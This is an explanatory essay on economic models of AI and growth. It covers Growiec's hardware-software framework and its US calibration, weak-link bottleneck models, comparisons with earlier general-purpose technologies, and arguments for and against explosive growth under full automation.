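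It also treats AI as a second wave of the Digital Revolution rather than a revolution of its own. AI makes software more versatile and widely applicable, but the software's function is still to give instructions to programmable machines. Growiec and colleagues compare AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which greatly extended what steam power had begun. *Industry 4.0?* uses the same argument against the popular label "Fourth Industrial Revolution", because digital machines replace thought, whereas industrial machines replaced muscles.

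The classification reasonably describes what AI does, but it could make AI sound less important than the framework implies. Growiec sees adaptive, general-purpose AI as the only likely route to full automation, and in his model no other change affects long-run growth as much.

### Better algorithms start the transition, and hardware sets the pace

Better algorithms (a higher ψ) matter more as digital software takes over more of the thinking. Suppose people supply 100 units of thinking, digital software supplies 1, and the two are interchangeable. Doubling ψ then raises the total from 101 to 102, or about 1%. If digital software already supplies 100 units, the same doubling raises the total from 200 to 300, or 50%.

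In Growiec's model, improvements in algorithms eventually stop mattering for growth, because software becomes so plentiful that hardware limits output. Growiec assumes that ψ levels off, but the result would hold even if ψ rose forever. The stock of knowledge, A, has no maximum, so software per machine can keep growing even after ψ levels off. Output per machine is still limited because hardware and software are complements.

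Near that ceiling, output is simply proportional to capital. Its growth rate in *Industry 4.0?* is

growth = (share of output invested × output per unit of capital) − depreciation

A hypothetical fully automated economy that invests 25% of its output and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year would need annual output worth 1.2 times its capital to grow by 25% a year. Annual output in rich countries is now only about a third of the value of their capital, so each unit of capital would have to produce between three and four times as much.

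Growiec and colleagues expect growth of 20–30% a year because they assume that compute will keep growing at that pace, which they call Moore's law. They extrapolate this assumption from the past rather than derive it from the model. The range is well below the 58% a year that Hilbert and López found for computing capacity.

The forecast also requires other machines to multiply as quickly as computers. The model adds processors, tractors and factory robots together in K, but extra processors can't do the work of tractors or robots. *The Economics of p(doom)* refers to the growth of "compute and robots", which is a more demanding condition than growth in compute alone, and assumes that energy will not be a bottleneck. The 2024 paper likewise leaves out raw materials, energy and data.

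This growth forecast does not use the yearly gains in the efficiency of frontier AI. Growiec and Prettner say in a footnote that they expect economic growth to catch up with the growth of general-purpose compute and robots, not with the much faster growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Whether algorithms improve 3-fold or 10-fold a year could change their view of when the transition begins, but not of how fast the economy grows after it.

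### What the American data show

Growiec and colleagues applied the framework to the United States from 1968 to 2019. They used job descriptions to divide working hours into manual and cognitive work, and investment records to divide capital into physical capital and digital software. Their baseline assumes that the mix of tasks within each job never changed. An alternative version uses data from West Germany to adjust for changes in that mix. The table shows how many percentage points each input contributed to average growth of 2.71% a year.

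| Input | Baseline | Job content changes |
|---|---|---|
| Human cognitive work | 1.13 (42%) | 1.14 (42%) |
| Digital software | 0.75 (28%) | 1.28 (47%) |
| Physical capital | 0.64 (24%) | 0.34 (12%) |
| Human physical labour | 0.17 (6%) | −0.11 (−4%) |
| Unexplained | 0.02 (1%) | 0.06 (2%) |

Digital software made a large contribution in both versions, but whether it contributed more than human thinking depends on how the content of jobs changed. Growiec and colleagues chose the model's parameters partly to match average growth, so the tiny size of the unexplained part is not evidence that the model is right.

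The contribution of digital software doesn't measure the contribution of better algorithms either. Growiec and colleagues calculated the stock of software from past investment, without measuring ψ separately from the computers that run the software. They also multiplied both kinds of software by technological knowledge, which they assumed grew by 1.5% a year. Their figures imply that this assumption alone accounts for roughly 0.8 of the 2.71 points.

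The boundary between hardware and software is rough too. Growiec and colleagues had no direct information on how much of a machine's value lies in its software, so they made what they call a tentative assumption that equipment used in more cognitive jobs contains more software. By this method, software made up 48% of American capital in 2019.

### Complements until now

The calibration gives an elasticity of substitution of 0.83 between hardware and software, and 0.36 between human cognitive work and digital software. Values below 1 mean the two inputs are complements. Physical capital and physical labour are perfect substitutes in the model.

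Growiec and colleagues set these elasticities and the model's other parameters to match average growth, labour's average share of income (61%) and the slightly higher pay for cognitive work, so the elasticities are not direct measurements. They also chose a form of the model in which people and digital software are complements, because full automation was impossible in the period they studied. The value of 0.36 therefore describes how strong the complementarity must be if the rest of the model is right, but it is not independent evidence that people and software were complements.

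The calibration implies that labour's share of income rose, which fits poorly with the trends it is meant to explain. When people and digital software are complements, rapid growth in software makes human thinking relatively scarce and raises its share of income. In a rough reconstruction that assumes each input grew at its average rate throughout, the published parameters imply that labour's share rose from about 53% in 1968 to about 62% in 2019. Growiec and colleagues, however, list falling labour shares among the trends of the digital era. The fall may have had other causes, such as greater market power for large firms, or software may already have been a better substitute for people than the calibration allows.

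The same mechanism affects their account of past growth. They found that digital software contributed less to growth from the mid-2000s, and suggested that this was a lull in automation before a wave driven by AI. But in a model with such strong complementarity, each addition to software is worth less when human work does not keep up, so software's contribution would decline somewhat even without a lull in automation.

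### What changes if software can replace thinking

With hardware held fixed, the forecast depends heavily on whether people and digital software remain complements. With every quantity expressed relative to its average over 1968–2019, the published parameters give:

output = [0.44 × hardware^(−0.2) + 0.56 × software^(−0.2)]^(−5)

software = [0.71 × human^(−1.74) + 0.29 × digital^(−1.74)]^(−1/1.74)

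If digital software becomes unlimited while human work stays the same, the digital term in the second formula disappears. Total software then rises by only 22%, and output by 12%. If digital software can replace human thinking, total software can also become unlimited, and the software term disappears from the first formula. Output then approaches 0.44^(−5), or about 61 times its starting level.

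The next table is also arithmetic. The second column uses the published formula. The third uses the same weights but treats people and software as perfect substitutes, so software = 0.71 × human + 0.29 × digital. Human work and hardware stay fixed throughout.

| Digital software | Output if complements | Output if substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.08× | 1.15× |
| 10× | 1.11× | 2.0× |
| 100× | 1.12× | 5.0× |
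| 1,000× | 1.12× | 11× |
| 1,000,000× | 1.12× | 37× |
| Unlimited | 1.12× | 61× |

Even with perfect substitution, a thousand times as much software gives only an 11-fold gain, far below the 61-fold ceiling. The ceilings also depend on the starting point. If each input had grown at its average rate, the ceilings from 2019 levels would be about 5% for complements and about 50-fold for substitutes.

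Nothing in Growiec's equations turns people from complements into substitutes. While people are complements, the economy will still be short of human thinking however high ψ rises. To model full automation, Growiec has to change the form of the function himself. His argument that better algorithms make this change possible is plausible, but it depends on algorithms becoming general enough to do every essential task, which a rise in ψ does not represent.

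### The case for expecting the change

Growiec and colleagues argue that the complementarity comes from how people and machines divide up work. Suppose a task has two steps, and a computer can do only the first. Computers and people are then complements in the whole task, even though a computer can fully replace a person in the first step. Once a computer can do the second step too, the complementarity disappears. On this view, half a century of data on partly automated work can't rule out a sudden change when machines become able to do the last step.

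They add that they know of no physical obstacle to software performing any cognitive task a person can do. A brain has a fixed capacity, whereas software can run on as many computers as its owner can afford. They also cite surveys in which AI researchers expect machines to match people eventually. These arguments make full automation plausible but don't show when it might happen, and the surveys contain expert forecasts rather than observations of the economy.

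The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* adds an argument from competition. A firm that keeps slow human decision-makers will lose ground to rivals that replace them, so people will have an incentive to hand over control even if they would prefer to keep it. The revision also loosens the technical condition for growth through the accumulation of machines alone, which requires only an elasticity of substitution above some threshold greater than 1, rather than perfect substitution. It also cites a result from Growiec's earlier work that fully automating either production or research would be enough.

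The argument from competition is stronger for ordinary business than for work that the law or customers require a person to do. Courts, hospitals and parliaments face some pressure to cut costs, but a parliament can't lose its work to a cheaper rival. This matters for the forecast because Growiec and Prettner count political and military decisions among the essential tasks, so a growth explosion in their model requires AI to take over those decisions. If people kept making them, growth would still rise, but human decision-making would limit it.

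The gains from full automation would be uneven. In the simplest case, with perfect competition and perfect substitution, Growiec and colleagues expect wages to stay constant while output grows rapidly, so labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Living standards would then depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared the returns.

### If full automation never comes

Without full automation, long-run growth in the framework depends on how existing knowledge affects research, which *Industry 4.0?* represents with the exponent φ. If φ is 1 or more, knowledge helps later research enough for exponential growth to continue, but if φ is lower, growth slows.

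| Scenario | Can machines do every essential task? | Further condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | No | φ below 1 | Slows steadily, or stops if knowledge also decays |
| Balanced growth | No | φ of 1 or more | About 2–3% a year, or slightly more |
| Accelerated growth | Yes | — | Follows compute, perhaps 20–30% a year |
| Singularity | Yes | A radically new kind of programmable hardware | Faster still |

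These growth rates assume a constant population. Growiec argues that search engines, digital libraries and AI have made it easier for researchers to use existing knowledge, which would raise φ. But Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen, which suggests that this benefit has not offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If so, stagnation is a more serious possibility than Growiec and colleagues imply by calling it a "highly restrictive scenario".

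### Weak links and bottlenecks

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain how an economy could come very close to full automation and keep growing at an ordinary pace. They divide production into many tasks, all of them essential, so that output depends mostly on the weakest:

output = A × [m^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1−m)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is capital, L is labour and m is the share of tasks that machines can do. The exponent ρ is negative because the tasks are complements. A here stands for general improvements in productivity.

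If ρ is −1 (an elasticity of 0.5), output can't exceed A × L / (1−m)² even with unlimited machines. When machines can do half the tasks, this limit is 4 times what people could produce alone. At 90% it is 100 times, and at 99% it is 10,000 times. Further automation raises the limit because people can concentrate on fewer tasks.

Suppose A and the number of workers stay constant, and each year machines become able to do 1% of the remaining tasks. The ceiling then rises by about 2% a year, and output can grow steadily at the same rate while human work shrinks towards a tiny fraction of all tasks. In one example by Aghion and colleagues, labour still earns about two thirds of national income in the long run. They explain this through Baumol's cost disease. Goods that machines make become cheap, so people spend a growing share of their income on whatever is still hard to improve.

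The bottleneck model and the hardware–software framework are more similar than their conclusions suggest. If m reaches exactly 1 in the bottleneck model, the labour term disappears and output becomes A × K, so output is proportional to capital, much as it is under full automation in Growiec's model. The two differ on whether machines will ever do the last essential tasks.

How quickly they approach that point also matters. If machines took over 10% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, the ceiling would rise by about 23% a year, although the economy would also have to build enough machines to keep up. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which research in different fields is linked, and growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bottlenecks are therefore a reason to expect slow growth only if automation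 of the remaining tasks will also be slow.

Recent work on the American economy gives that argument some support. In a preliminary draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that within individual tasks, capital's productivity has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. Automation has therefore contributed to growth mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. According to a summary of their talk in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), this accounts for around half of past growth.

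Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that an earlier draft suggested AI would raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that large gains must wait until machines can do the vast majority of weak-link tasks. He adds that weak links may bring some dangers forward, because an AI that is superhuman only at hacking, for example, could do great damage by breaking a single essential link.

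The size of a bottleneck also depends on how broadly economists define software. Software in the narrow sense makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, an unlimited supply of software would raise output by only about 2%. The hardware–software calibration gives 12% because its definition of software is far broader and includes part of the value of ordinary equipment. Both figures are based on the assumption that new software would do more of what software already does, and not take over work that people do now.

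*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that the last bottleneck is people's ability to check the work of machines. It argues that even if AI did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity. That 1% would indeed rule out infinite growth, but in the example above, with ρ at −1, it would still allow output to rise to thousands of times today's level as machines accumulated.

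*GATE* leaves this dispute open by letting users set how strongly AI and human work complement each other. This is sensible, but any growth forecast from such a model depends on the value the user chooses.

### AI as an ordinary general-purpose technology

Some economists expect AI to affect growth much as electricity or computers did. They call such inventions general-purpose technologies, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead people to develop complementary inventions. Companies often have to reorganise before they benefit. Productivity may therefore stagnate or fall before it rises, a pattern known as the J-curve.

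In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Martin Baily, David Byrne and colleagues compare generative AI with three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity until most people had one, and then its effect on growth faded. The electric dynamo had a longer effect because it kept improving and prompted further innovation across the economy. The microscope made research itself more productive. They conclude that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, but that the gains may arrive slowly because businesses have usually taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

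Slow adoption can make a large gain hard to see in growth statistics. If AI raised output by 20% over twenty years, it would add only about 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* gives a much lower estimate. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably affect within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%, to get a total productivity gain of less than 0.7% over the decade. The method is sound for small changes, but the estimate of what AI could do came from studies of early language models. If AI could profitably do five times as much of the work, the same calculation would give more than 3%. That figure would still exclude gains from new products and faster research.

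Growiec and Prettner agree that AI is a general-purpose technology, but argue that comparisons with earlier ones fail if AI can do research or all human cognitive work, since electricity could do neither. This is a good reason not to treat electricity's record as an upper limit for AI. But it does not show that companies will reorganise faster than they did for earlier technologies, so the effects of very capable AI could still arrive late, as the J-curve describes.

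### Could growth become explosive?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu review the arguments for and against a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. The main argument in favour is that an economy could build AI workers just as it builds machines. More output would pay for more AI workers, who would produce more output and also improve technology.

If technology also raises what each unit of capital can produce, the growth rate keeps rising. In the earlier example, annual output worth 1.2 times the capital stock gave growth of 25% a year. If better technology doubled that ratio to 2.4, growth would rise to 55%, and another doubling would take it to 115%.

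Growiec and colleagues reject the idea that growth will accelerate endlessly. They treat all technological progress as progress in software, because physical action needs energy and the laws of physics limit how efficiently any machine can use it. In their model, full automation raises growth to a new constant rate unless someone invents a radically new kind of hardware.

Their physical argument is correct in the very long run but less helpful for this century. They note that the energy a computer needs for a given calculation has halved every year and a half for about 60 years, a roughly trillion-fold improvement. This improvement must eventually end, but growth could accelerate for a long time before it does. Their framework counts faster chips as additional capital, so some of that acceleration would appear as growth in hardware.

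Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and find that most are unlikely to be decisive on their own. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence is unwarranted. This is a fair assessment, because much depends on how quickly companies could build power stations, chip factories and robots, and better AI algorithms would speed up only some of that work.
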